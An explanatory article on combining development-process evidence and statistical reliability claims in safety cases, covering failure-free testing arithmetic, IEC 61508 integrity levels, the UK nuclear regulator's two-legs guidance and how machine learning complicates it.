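# Combining Development Quality and Reliability Claims in Safety Cases for Machine Learning

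## Safety cases, the two kinds of evidence, and what machine learning changes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and other hazardous equipment write safety cases, and regulators examine them before letting the equipment operate. When the system contains software, the evidence is of two kinds. Process evidence concerns how people specified, built, checked and managed the system. The other kind, usually tests of the finished product, supports a reliability claim, which is a bound on how often the system fails, held with a stated confidence. Engineers have argued since at least the early 1990s about how much each kind can justify, alone or combined with the other. That debate was about programs that people wrote line by line, and machine learning reopens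 it because an algorithm derives the program's behaviour from data.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) divides a case into three elements: a claim that states the desired property, evidence about the system's design and construction, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The explicit argument was new. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airplanes, lists 71 objectives that developers of the most critical software must meet, but it doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. A safety case states this rationale so that critics can challenge it. Rushby adds that the steps of such an argument are inductive, meaning that each gives strong grounds for its claim but not proof.

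The safety consultancy Adelard developed claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), one of two widely used notations for safety cases. For a hypothetical chemical vessel with a software trip that opens a relief valve when the pressure passes a limit, the CAE case might run as follows.

- Claim: with the trip fitted, the vessel will rupture no more than once in 1,000 years.
  - Argument: a rupture needs both a dangerous rise in pressure and a failure to relieve it, so multiply the frequency of the rises by the probability of the failure.
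    - Sub-claim A: dangerous rises happen no more than once in ten years. Evidence: plant records.
    - Sub-claim B: opening the valve at the set limit relieves the pressure in time. Evidence: engineering calculations and trials of the valve.
    - Sub-claim C: the trip fails on no more than one rise in 100. Evidence: 299 simulated rises without a failure, together with records of the specification, the design reviews and the code checks.

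A perfectly reliable system can still be unsafe if sub-claim B is false. If the engineers set the limit too high, the trip will meet its specification and pass every test, but the vessel will burst. When Rushby wrote, investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but they had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that software implemented. Years earlier, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), from a study group advising the UK's nuclear safety authorities, had similarly concluded that errors in eliciting and specifying requirements generally have the most serious effects. An unreliable system can also be safe, since a trip that keeps opening the valve for no reason is expensive but may endanger nobody.

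### How a program that never wears out can have a failure probability

A steel valve fails at random because it corrodes or cracks, whereas software faults are systematic: a design mistake makes the program fail whenever certain conditions arise. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concede that software reliability is meaningless in this sense, since a program is either correct or incorrect. They attribute the randomness to the program's inputs, which come from the plant or aircraft and which nobody can predict in detail. Some of those inputs trigger a fault, so failures occur at random even though the program itself contains no randomness.

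If Q(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and F is the set of inputs on which the program fails, then the probability of failure is the sum of Q(x) over every x in F. F depends on the program, but the distribution Q, which engineers call the operational profile, depends on where the program is used, so the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite operating systems as a familiar case. They also warn that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. If a vendor sells the pressure trip to a second plant, where pressure climbs faster, F stays the same but Q changes, so the old 299 tests may be weak evidence of reliability there.

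Some safety equipment, such as the trip or a reactor's emergency shutdown system, stands idle until something else goes wrong. The natural measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when a dangerous condition requires it to act. For equipment that controls something continuously, engineers use a failure rate, usually per hour. But safety-related failures of flight controls are most probable at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight may be more sensible than one per hour.

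Nobody knows either number for certain, so a claim about either one must include a level of confidence. A pfd below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence is a different claim from the same bound with 60% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that if they rewrote their 1993 paper, the main change would be more emphasis on this kind of confidence.

Industry often states its targets in the terms of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The certification company Intertek (2026) lists the failure bands for each level. For functions that act only on rare demands, SIL 1 means an average pfd between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, and each further level is ten times stricter, reaching 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. Functions in frequent or continuous use have bands for failures per hour instead,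 from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. Each level also comes with recommended development techniques, and combining a numerical target with a list of practices in this way has drawn criticism.

### The failure-free test rule

Suppose a tester puts n simulated demands to the trip and it handles every one. If the true pfd is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse system has a smaller chance still. Now choose n large enough that

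(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

A system with a pfd of p or worse would then pass the test with probability at most 1 − C, so a run without failures supports the claim "pfd ≤ p" at confidence C. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so the tester needs roughly 3/p demands.

| Level | pfd band (low demand) | Weaker edge of the band, p | Failure-free tests for pfd ≤ p at 95% confidence |
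|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | about 30,000 |

Passing 29 tests without a failure does not make a product SIL 1, because its developers must also meet the standard's development requirements. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of tests needed from 299 to 459. Deciding in advance to allow one failure increases it to 473 at 95% confidence. The 95% means that a system with failure probability p would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that this particular system meets the bound, but that claim also requires some belief about the system from before the test, which the table does not include.

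The arithmetic is easy, but its assumptions are harder to satisfy. The tests must be representative, so the tester has to draw the demands from the operational profile. Engineers looking for bugs rightly favour odd and extreme inputs instead, but passing those tests gives no direct estimate of the pfd in service. The tests must also be independent. Three hundred pressure curves that differ only in the second decimal place are closer to one test than to three hundred.

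Then a person or a checking program, which testers call the oracle, has to notice every failure. Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether each answer is correct often makes a test take much longer than the program's own running time. If the oracle misses half of all failures, at random, the pfd that a clean run supports is twice the figure in the table.

Finally, the system must not change. When a test exposes a fault and the engineers repair it, the count of failure-free tests starts again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the harm a bad repair can do has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the system for a long time afterwards without trouble from it.

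### Where testing runs out

Testing to 10⁻⁴ is still feasible. If a simulated demand takes a minute, 30,000 of them take three weeks. Civil aviation has good reason to require a far stricter figure, less than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

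For continuous operation at a failure rate of λ per hour, the probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and the test rule becomes t ≥ 3/λ at 95% confidence. If λ is 10⁻⁹, the test must run for at least three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission (about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour), and calculated only the expected time to the first failure. That time is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

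Testers can sometimes run tests faster than real time. In the same paper's figures, a system that receives one input a month, and that a tester can exercise in a tenth of a second, needs only 16 days of testing. This is why large claims about rarely used protection systems are much easier to test than claims about control systems. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs every second, which leaves no idle time to skip.

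Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem in terms of belief. They calculated that if an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, its chance of surviving a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The observer can therefore give even odds that the program will run for another t₀ hours without failure, but even odds on 10⁹ failure-free hours require observing 10⁹ such hours first. A strong prior belief in the program's reliability would shorten the observation, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and is willing to test for a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

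Engineers had hoped to get around this by tracking a program's improvement as testers removed bugs, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six repairs. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Engineers also hoped to run several separately written versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. The small failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independent failures would produce.

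The conclusion still holds fairly well, with one amendment. By 2011 cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the weak point was now the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the oracle. They also denied having set a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on software claims, which other writers had assumed they had. They said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

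### What process evidence can and cannot support

If testing leaves a gap in the evidence, the obvious way to fill it is with evidence about how people built the system. The international standard relies on this. The draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but IEC still lets a developer who has met every requirement claim the numerical target for the function. In the draft of the part on software, the techniques for avoiding and controlling faults become more demanding as the required level rises.

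Littlewood and Strigini think this confuses evidence that a program has no faults with evidence that it rarely fails. Design reviews, coding rules and proofs aim to produce a fault-free program. Evidence that this work was done well raises what they call the probability of perfection, the chance that the program has no faults. It doesn't bound how often the program fails if a fault remains. An assessor might be 90% sure that the pressure trip is perfect and still have no idea whether, if it isn't, it fails on one demand in a million or one in five.

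Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers how likely a development method is to succeed on its next project, given that it succeeded on all n previous ones. An observer with no prior opinion should expect success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new product misses its target, far too high to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that someone established that the earlier products met their targets and that the new project resembles the old ones, though nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects.

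Still, process evidence can establish things that no amount of operational testing can. A reviewer can examine the branch of code that handles a once-in-a-century condition, which 30,000 representative tests will probably never reach. A hazard analysis can catch a pressure limit that is too high. The test result itself also depends on process evidence, since only records of the work can show that the tester sampled the right profile, logged every failure, and tested the version that the company shipped. Testing, in turn, can expose mistakes that every reviewer missed. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that combining good process evidence with a long failure-free run leaves an observer more confident than either would alone, though the gain is not dramatic for very strict targets. The combination is worth much more for the more modest targets of most protection systems, and the UK's nuclear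 regulator requires both.

### What learning changes

Suppose the chemical plant adds a camera and a neural network that must raise an alarm when vapour escapes from a pipe joint. Engineers collect thousands of images and label each one as a leak or not a leak. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The engineers then freeze the weights, so the network computes a fixed function from images to answers. Its failures are as systematic as the pressure trip's, and the same definition of pfd applies.

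Whether a model is frozen before it enters service matters for its safety case. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, mostly sets aside systems that keep learning in service. Developers of such systems would have to demonstrate that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

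Machine learning weakens process evidence the most. Adelard describes current AI applications as generally lacking a specification of their expected behaviour. For the pressure trip, "open the valve above this pressure" is most of the specification. Nobody can write an equivalent sentence for detecting escaping vapour in every light, in rain and against every background, and if somebody could, there would be less reason to train a network. The labelled images stand in for the missing specification, but they show the right answer only for those images, so a reviewer has no complete statement of requirements to check the product against.

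A reviewer also cannot trace the designers' intentions into the product. Rushby describes conventional development as running from requirements through specifications to executable code, with evidence that each level agrees with the one above. A reviewer can therefore ask what a given line of the trip's code is for. No designer chose a purpose for any individual weight in the network, and Adelard lists this lack of traceability among the difficulties of assuring AI. The training program is ordinary software that engineers can and should inspect, but even a flawless training program will produce a poor network from poor data. A systematic fault may now be a gap in the data, such as missing photographs of leaks at night. Process evidence therefore has to cover who collected the images, which conditions they left out, and how anyone checked the labels.

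There are also now too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. If the trip reads two sensors with 4,096 levels each, it has about 17 million possible inputs at any instant, and a computer could try them all. A small grey image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values. It is sometimes overlooked that the failure-free rule does not depend on the number of dimensions. Passing tests on 299 representative images supports a bound of 10⁻² per image, just as passing tests on 299 representative pressure rises supports that bound per rise. A representative sample of images is harder to get, however. Plant records can give an engineer a usable distribution of pressure curves, but for images the tester has to gather photographs and hope that they resemble those the camera will capture in future operation.

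A system's behaviour on a few tested inputs is not a reliable guide to its behaviour on similar inputs. Littlewood and colleagues warned in 1998 that the discontinuous logic of ordinary software limits what successful tests can show about its future behaviour. Image classifiers can likewise give different labels to two pictures that look identical to a person.

Machine learning also makes the other assumptions behind the test rule harder to meet. The oracle is now usually a person who labels images, and people mislabel some of them. A thousand frames from one camera on one afternoon count as far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Retraining the network after a failure can change weights throughout it, which can change its outputs on images unrelated to the failure, so tests passed by the earlier version no longer count for the new one.

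Accuracy per image has to be converted into a probability of failure per demand. An accuracy of 99% on a held-out set of images is a failure probability of about 10⁻² per image, if the set is representative. A demand on this system, however, is a leak, which may last for hundreds of frames. The network has many chances to detect the leak, but whatever hid the vapour in the first frame, perhaps fog or glare, will probably hide it in the next.

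The general standard is only beginning to cover this kind of software. IEC's 2025 draft sorts what people call artificial intelligence into "software technology classes". The draft applies directly to class I algorithms, but to class II only when combined with further requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Voting on IEC's 2026 text under the same title closed on 13 November 2026.

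## The UK nuclear rule that requires both kinds of evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates the safety of nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its inspectors judge safety cases against a set of Safety Assessment Principles. One of these, ESS.27, covers computer-based safety systems whose reliability depends significantly on software. Under ESS.27, the licensee (the company that runs the site) should show that the developers complied with appropriate standards and practices throughout the software's development. ONR's reason is that these systems are usually too complex for the traditional methods of assessing reliability.

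Inspectors apply ESS.27 using ONR's guide NS-TAST-GD-046, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which describes a procedure with two "legs". The first, production excellence, is a demonstration of high quality in every stage of producing the system. For the second, independent confidence-building measures (ICBMs), people independent of the suppliers check the finished system and how it was produced, using methods that differ from those used in production. Both legs already appear in the guide's second issue, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008).

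Calling this guidance a "rule" slightly overstates it. ONR wrote the principles and the guide for its own inspectors, and says what licensees "should" do. A licensee can depart from the guidance if it justifies its approach and shows that the system still meets its safety objectives.

### What each leg contains

For production excellence, ONR expects the following.

- The developers follow accepted standards for designing safety software.
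- They work under a modern quality management system.
- They test every function. Before installation, people who took no part in specifying or designing the system verify each phase of the work and validate the whole system against its specification. After installation, people who also took no part in the manufacture devise a demonstration that the system works with the plant. The programme includes dynamic testing, which means running the complete system and observing its behaviour.

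The ICBMs cover much of the same ground again, with different people.

- A team independent of the suppliers makes what ONR calls a "searching analysis" of the final product.
- The team checks the design and production processes, including whether the specification was adequate and whether the developers kept to it.
- It assesses the entire testing programme and confirms that the tests trace back to the specification.

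The team should use different methods from the supplier's wherever that is reasonably practicable. It should also wait until the manufacturer has finished its own checks, because ONR wants the measures applied to the product the manufacturer delivers.

Production excellence includes tests of the finished system, and the ICBMs include an audit of the process, so the two legs don't correspond neatly to process evidence and reliability claims. The legs differ mostly in who does the work and by what methods. Direct evidence for a failure probability comes from statistical testing, which a licensee can place in either leg. Other regulators divide the evidence differently. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software asks for evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. Organisations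 from nine countries belong to the task force, including ONR.

The depth of the independent analysis depends on the system's class, with class 1 the most important to safety. For example, static analysis examines the source code without running it. For class 3, a design review may be enough. For class 2, the team may add an analysis of the order in which instructions run and how data passes between them. For class 1, ONR also expects formal inspections and analysis of boundary values and run-time errors. All of this requires the source code, so ONR expects licensees to make reasonable efforts to obtain it for every class. This is already difficult for off-the-shelf instruments, because the licensee needs the manufacturer's cooperation.

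### What happens when one leg is weak

If an assessment of production excellence finds weaknesses, the licensee should apply compensating measures that target them. Suppose the supplier of the chemical plant's pressure trip, the example from the previous section, kept no records of its code reviews. The licensee might compensate by running a static analysis tool over the code, but it could not then count the same analysis as an ICBM. The ICBM would have to be suitably different, though ONR accepts that static analysis with a second tool is often different enough. A very strong leg may reduce what the other has to provide, but ONR insists that "both legs need to be sound".

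When the independent team finds a significant number of faults through the ICBMs, ONR questions the quality of the production process. This is reasonable because the team examines a product that the manufacturer has already reviewed, tested and declared finished. Every fault it finds is one that the manufacturer's own checks missed, and whatever let those faults through has probably let others through too. Besides correcting the errors, the licensee must therefore re-examine the production process thoroughly to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat the ICBMs on the corrected system.

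This is less mechanical than the failure-free test rule, under which any repair resets the count to zero. ONR asks for "sufficient repetition" of the measures and gives no figure for how many faults are significant, so the inspector has to judge both.

### The numerical limits

ONR limits the claim for any computer-based system without a robust justification to a pfd of about 3 × 10⁻¹. A licensee that has not completed the two legs can therefore claim only that the computer will work on about seven demands in ten. ONR chose this figure so that claims of around 10⁻¹, the weaker edge of SIL 1, would clearly need the full procedure.

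By the failure-free rule, nine tests without a failure support a claim of 3 × 10⁻¹ at 95% confidence, and 44 support 10⁻¹ at 99%. A tester could finish either set in an afternoon, so the difficulty of testing cannot be the reason the threshold is so low. ONR evidently does not think so few successful tests justify even a modest claim about a complex system.

A licensee also cannot avoid the threshold by combining small claims. Four systems that each fail on one demand in ten have a combined pfd of 10⁻⁴ only if they fail independently, and a shared software fault could make all four fail. ONR therefore tells inspectors that the combined pfd claimed for low-integrity systems acting in the same sequence of events should be no lower than about 10⁻¹. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software uses the same example of four systems and rules out the practice.

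At the other end, ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best pfd that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it leaves open the possibility that advances in software engineering could support a lower figure. The task force is a little less categorical and says regulators should treat claims of a lower pfd with "extreme caution". The limit is a judgement about complexity and about everything else that could be wrong with the evidence, for which ONR cites international guidance and the 1998 report of the study group that advised the UK's nuclear safety authorities. Again, the volume of testing doesn't explain the limit. A pfd of 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence needs about 460,000 failure-free tests. At a minute each, they would occupy one test rig for ten and a half months, which is expensive but feasible.

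Between these two limits, ONR links a system's class to the techniques IEC 61508 recommends and to the claims ONR will accept.

| Class | Techniques ONR initially expects | Claim ONR initially accepts (pfd) | Best claim if the assessment goes well (pfd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The table has no row for SIL 3. ONR initially expects SIL 4 techniques for every class 1 system, including one with a claimed pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in the standard's SIL 3 band. ONR's range also stops at 10⁻⁴, the weaker end of the standard's SIL 4 band, which continues down to 10⁻⁵.

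The last two columns matter most for what follows. According to ONR, a licensee with a class 3 system can improve its claim from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻², for example by rigorously applying the full range of SIL 1 techniques, together with an appropriate selection of SIL 2 techniques. The licensee can therefore claim a lower failure probability by applying more techniques, although no calculation links the techniques to that probability.

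All these claims carry a confidence of 95–99%. Analysts normally use best estimates, meaning 50% confidence, when they separately calculate a plant's overall accident risk. Demonstrating a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 failure-free tests at 99% confidence but only about 7,000 at 50%.

Some functions need to be far more reliable than these limits allow for any single computer. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, the reactor protection had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷. The designers typically claimed 10⁻³ for the primary protection system and 10⁻⁴ for a secondary one, and multiplied the two. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR says it is still an open question whether two complex computer-based systems can be shown to fail independently. Where a function needs a pfd better than 10⁻⁴, ONR therefore currently expects the second system to be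 simple hardware, though it will consider two different computer-based systems as a special case. The same difficulty would presumably arise if one neural network backed up another.

### Why statistical testing has only a supporting role

ONR "highly" recommends statistical testing for demonstrating numerical reliability. In an appendix to the guide, it says the tests must be representative and independent, the same conditions as in the failure-free rule. The system must also be in an identical state at the start of every test and have the same configuration as in operation. ONR warns that much of the effort goes into specifying the test profile and building the equipment that feeds the tests to the system, and that the oracle can be hard to create. It also restricts the method to systems that act on demand, which excludes systems that control the plant continuously.

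If the manufacturer has already done statistical testing as part of production excellence, the independent team need not repeat it, but should assess whether it was adequate. Manufacturers generally don't do this testing, so any statistical testing is likely to be among the independent confidence-building measures (ICBMs).

Despite the recommendation, ONR tells inspectors that the case for the software should rest mainly on deterministic methods. These aim to show that the system meets fixed engineering requirements, for example through compliance with standards, analysis of the code and tests of each function. Statistical results may support the case "where appropriate". ONR cites the nuclear standard IEC 61513, under which software reliability is usually a qualitative measure. Even when a licensee needs to quantify the effect of software faults, ONR wants the estimate to come from a qualitative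 evaluation of the design's complexity, the quality of development, the test results and any operating experience.

A good argument for this order of priority is that reviewers can examine the code for rare conditions that representative tests will probably never reach, and at a nuclear plant those conditions might have the worst consequences. The drawback is that the final number comes largely from judgement. An inspector with excellent development records and a clean static analysis but no statistical tests has no calculated reason to accept 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻².

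This compromise has been workable for ordinary software, but it suits machine learning much less well, because learning most weakens the evidence that ONR relies on most.

### Three readings of the two legs

The regulators' official position is that nothing fundamental has to change. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software states in its 2026 revision that its common positions "remain applicable" to AI, including machine learning. ONR had already commissioned a more detailed study from Adelard, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which mostly considered systems that finish learning before they enter service.

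Adelard found the high-level principles strong but thought the guidance would need interpretation and additional rationale, particularly for the two legs. To apply them to a new technology, a licensee has to know what each leg is supposed to establish, and Adelard could not find this stated clearly. "Production excellence" could mean that the process was excellent, or that its products were excellent too. The ICBMs could be a complete assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose, or only some extra checks. Adelard found wording in the guide to support each of these readings.

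It set out three ways in which the legs might combine.

One possibility is that each leg separately establishes that the system is fit for purpose. How much confidence the second leg adds then depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose each assessment would wrongly pass one unfit system in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly pass the same unfit system one time in a hundred. If both teams trust the same flawed specification, the figure may stay close to one in ten. Adelard described the diversity as accidental, because the independent team designs its checks without considering what the production assessment found. It suggested that choosing the checks based on those findings might work better.

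Alternatively, the production excellence leg might be sufficient on its own to show that the system is fit, while the independent team targets the places where it thinks that case is weakest. This should add the most confidence for a given effort. But the targeted checks are partial, so they cannot replace the case for production excellence if it fails.

Or the two legs might establish different things. Production excellence would establish only that the process and its documents, designs and test plans were excellent, and the ICBMs alone would establish that the system is fit for purpose. There would then be only one assessment of fitness. A good development record may make its conclusion more believable, but an observer who doubts that assessment has no second one to rely on.

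ONR's text does not settle whether either leg would be sufficient alone. Adelard noted that the metaphor of two legs suggests so, though practice doesn't seem to support this, especially for classes 2 and 3. ONR's insistence that both legs be sound also fits badly with this reading.

For a system like the vapour-detecting network in the previous section, the choice of interpretation moves the difficulty from one leg to the other without reducing it. If production excellence has to establish fitness for purpose, alone or alongside a second full assessment, the licensee must show from the records of data collection and training that the network will detect leaks, without a specification of what a leak looks like. If production excellence concerns only the quality of the work, good records of the data and training may be enough for that leg, but the independent team must then establish fitness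 for purpose on its own by examining a network whose weights have no readable meaning.

### The missing link from technique to failure probability

Adelard's main objection also applies to ordinary software. ONR's guide and the standards behind it prescribe techniques and grade them by the level of reliability required. Some techniques, such as timing measurements and statistical tests, give direct evidence about a property of the system. Others are used to find defects in the code and give only indirect evidence of reliability. For these, Adelard found "a lack of theories or detailed argumentation" linking the results to the properties that matter for the whole system.

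Setting out the argument as claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) shows the gap. If a static analysis tool reports no errors in the pressure trip's software, that evidence supports a direct claim, perhaps that the program never divides by zero or writes outside its allotted memory. But the safety case needs to claim that the trip fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, and nobody has a theory that supplies the argument from the first claim to the second. Littlewood and Strigini had made a related complaint about IEC 61508, that evidence of care in avoiding faults does not bound how often the remaining faults cause failures.

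According to Adelard, the experts who wrote the standards relied on experience to decide which techniques belong to which level. They had assessed many systems and formed a view of which techniques went with good results. Adelard was willing to suppose that they had enough experience to judge this, but it asked what evidence would be sufficient and pointed out that nobody explicitly validates the standards or keeps a record of the reasons behind them. It also distinguished a good policy from a good system. For example, using several differently developed programs may improve reliability on average, but a separate evaluation is needed to show whether, and by how much, it improved a specific system.

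For conventional software, long experience at least partly makes up for the missing theory. Inspectors have seen many protection systems built in the prescribed way and have some idea of how they turned out. Neural networks have no comparable history in nuclear safety. As Adelard observed, it is difficult to develop an equivalent approach for a new technology when the reasons for each technique are not on record. Those reasons would let someone work out what would serve the same purpose for a learned system.

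Statistical testing is the exception, because it bounds the pfd directly, without any theory about techniques. It works as well on a frozen network as on any other program, provided that the sample is representative and the oracle is reliable. It is therefore awkward that ONR gives this kind of evidence only a supporting role.

### What remains open for learned systems

Besides raising doubts about the rationale, Adelard's study for ONR listed questions that a licensee would face as soon as it tried to apply the two legs to a learned system.

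- What would production excellence consist of, when the standards for machine learning are generally new and it is unclear what compliance with them establishes?
- How could a team make a "complete" check of the final software, given the enormous number of possible inputs?
- Which tools could provide a searching analysis of the final system? Adelard mentioned static analysis, simulation and model checking, which is the automated checking of whether a system has a stated property.
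- How would an independent team check the design and production processes when these include gathering data and training a model?
- What would it mean for a testing programme to check "every system function"?
- What would statistical testing involve, given that developers may already use simulation heavily while building the model?
- How can anyone check a specification that exists only within the training data?

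These questions are not equally hard. The one about statistical testing has at least a partial answer in the failure-free rule. Adelard's own suggestions on data, such as keeping test data strictly separate from training data and adding extra examples of rare events, also give an auditor of the production process something definite to look for. (A test set enriched in this way no longer follows the operational profile, so it can't directly support a pfd.)

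The questions about searching analysis and the hidden specification seem much harder. Rigorous analysis of the source code is a large part of what ONR expects for a class 1 program. The code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, so even a perfect analysis of it would not show whether the network recognises vapour in fog. Adelard thought licensees could realistically understand a product's measured reliability, the scope of its training data and, in broad terms, why it made a decision. Explaining individual decisions in detail was probably not possible for most commercial products of 2021.

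As first steps, Adelard proposed modelling the three readings mathematically, under different assumptions about the kinds of error and how effective the checks are, to see which gave better regulatory outcomes. It also recommended that licensees state the properties their systems must have and argue for each one, instead of working through a list of techniques. In its plan for further work, it suggested that ONR consider a finer-grained use of CAE and property-based approaches "to replace" production excellence and ICBMs. It mentioned conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) as one way to combine evidence from development and operation.

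ONR has not incorporated any of this into the guide. It published Issue 7 in December 2023, two and a half years after the study, and recorded no technical changes from Issue 6.

### The 2023 pilot: assume that the AI fails

ONR and the Environment Agency, which handles environmental regulation of nuclear sites in England, took a more practical approach by running a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone deploys it. In *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), ONR described the sandbox as the world's first in nuclear regulation. Adelard wrote mock safety cases for two applications, and groups of specialists critiqued them in detail in workshops.

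The first application was a system to help find defects in plant structures. Human inspectors have about a 90% probability of detecting these defects. The system might advise on where to look or decide that some places need no inspection. The second application was a robot handling highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed container that technicians normally reach into through built-in gloves.

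Participants in one workshop discussed whether a licensee could make a numerical reliability claim for the robot's AI component. According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, they thought this was not possible at present. They noted that earlier attempts to assign a SIL to AI had also failed, and worried that attaching numbers could "drive the wrong behaviours". They thought testing was likely to be essential but might not be enough to support a reliability claim.

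They therefore advise the user to assume that the AI component fails, with a probability of failure of 1, where the consequences of failure could be significant. The user should also assume that any significant unintended consequences have happened. The rest of the system then has to be safe regardless.

Suppose that vapour leaks occur once in ten years at the chemical plant, and that an ordinary gas detector, which misses one leak in 100, backs up the neural network. If the network's pfd could be taken as 10⁻¹ in the safety case, and the network and the detector failed independently, a leak would go undetected about once in 10,000 years. With the network's pfd set to 1, the figure is once in 1,000 years, the same as without the network. Any improvement must come from the gas detector or from something else that is not AI.

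Participants in the workshop on the robot thought the key change needed to justify autonomous operation would be to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. The safety argument would then concern the strength of the walls, which engineers know how to calculate.

This assumption is harsher than ONR's treatment of ordinary software, which allows a claim of about 3 × 10⁻¹ before the software has any justification under ESS.27. A network that misses half of all leaks and one that misses one in 10,000 both receive no credit, so a developer gains nothing in the safety case by building the better one. The participants meant the assumption to last only until someone develops techniques to assess the uncertainty in AI. ONR and the Environment Agency stress that these findings from two applications are "not formal regulatory positions".

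The participants also suggested that industrial robots with AI components may accumulate many hours of operation, and that this record could serve as evidence of production excellence where the reliability claim is low. This fits poorly with the position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which allows licensees to count operating experience as a kind of test result but specifically not as evidence of design quality. The task force also requires the earlier use to match the new one in functions and inputs, which is hard to achieve for a component that may be sensitive to a change in lighting.

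A second sandbox, on computer vision and data classification, followed in 2025–26, and ONR (2026) published its report in May.

### Where the rule stands at the end of 2026

Adelard's 2021 study included a route map for bringing AI into the nuclear sector. The first phase, research to identify the gaps, was to take one to two years. In the second, over one to five years, ONR would update its principles and accept the first AI systems for low-integrity uses. The third, over three to ten years, would make critical systems justifiable, including some in control rooms. Nearly five years later, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), dated 4 March, reports that the industry is "still in the early stages of Phase 1". By Adelard's 2021 estimate, that phase should have ended by mid-2023, though Adelard had warned that the timescales could change with the speed of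 development and any obstacles. The updated map still includes the suggestion to replace production excellence and ICBMs with an approach based on properties.

The guide may soon change. Issue 7 is due for its next major review in December 2026, a date also given in ONR's list of current guidance, *Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs)*. ONR does not appear to have published an Issue 8 by early December. The principles the guide is based on are also under revision. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), ONR consulted on a new version from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final text in December. One stated aim is to align the principles with the latest developments in technology. If ONR rewrites ESS.27, it will have to revise the guide to match.

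## A classifier that inspects nuclear welds

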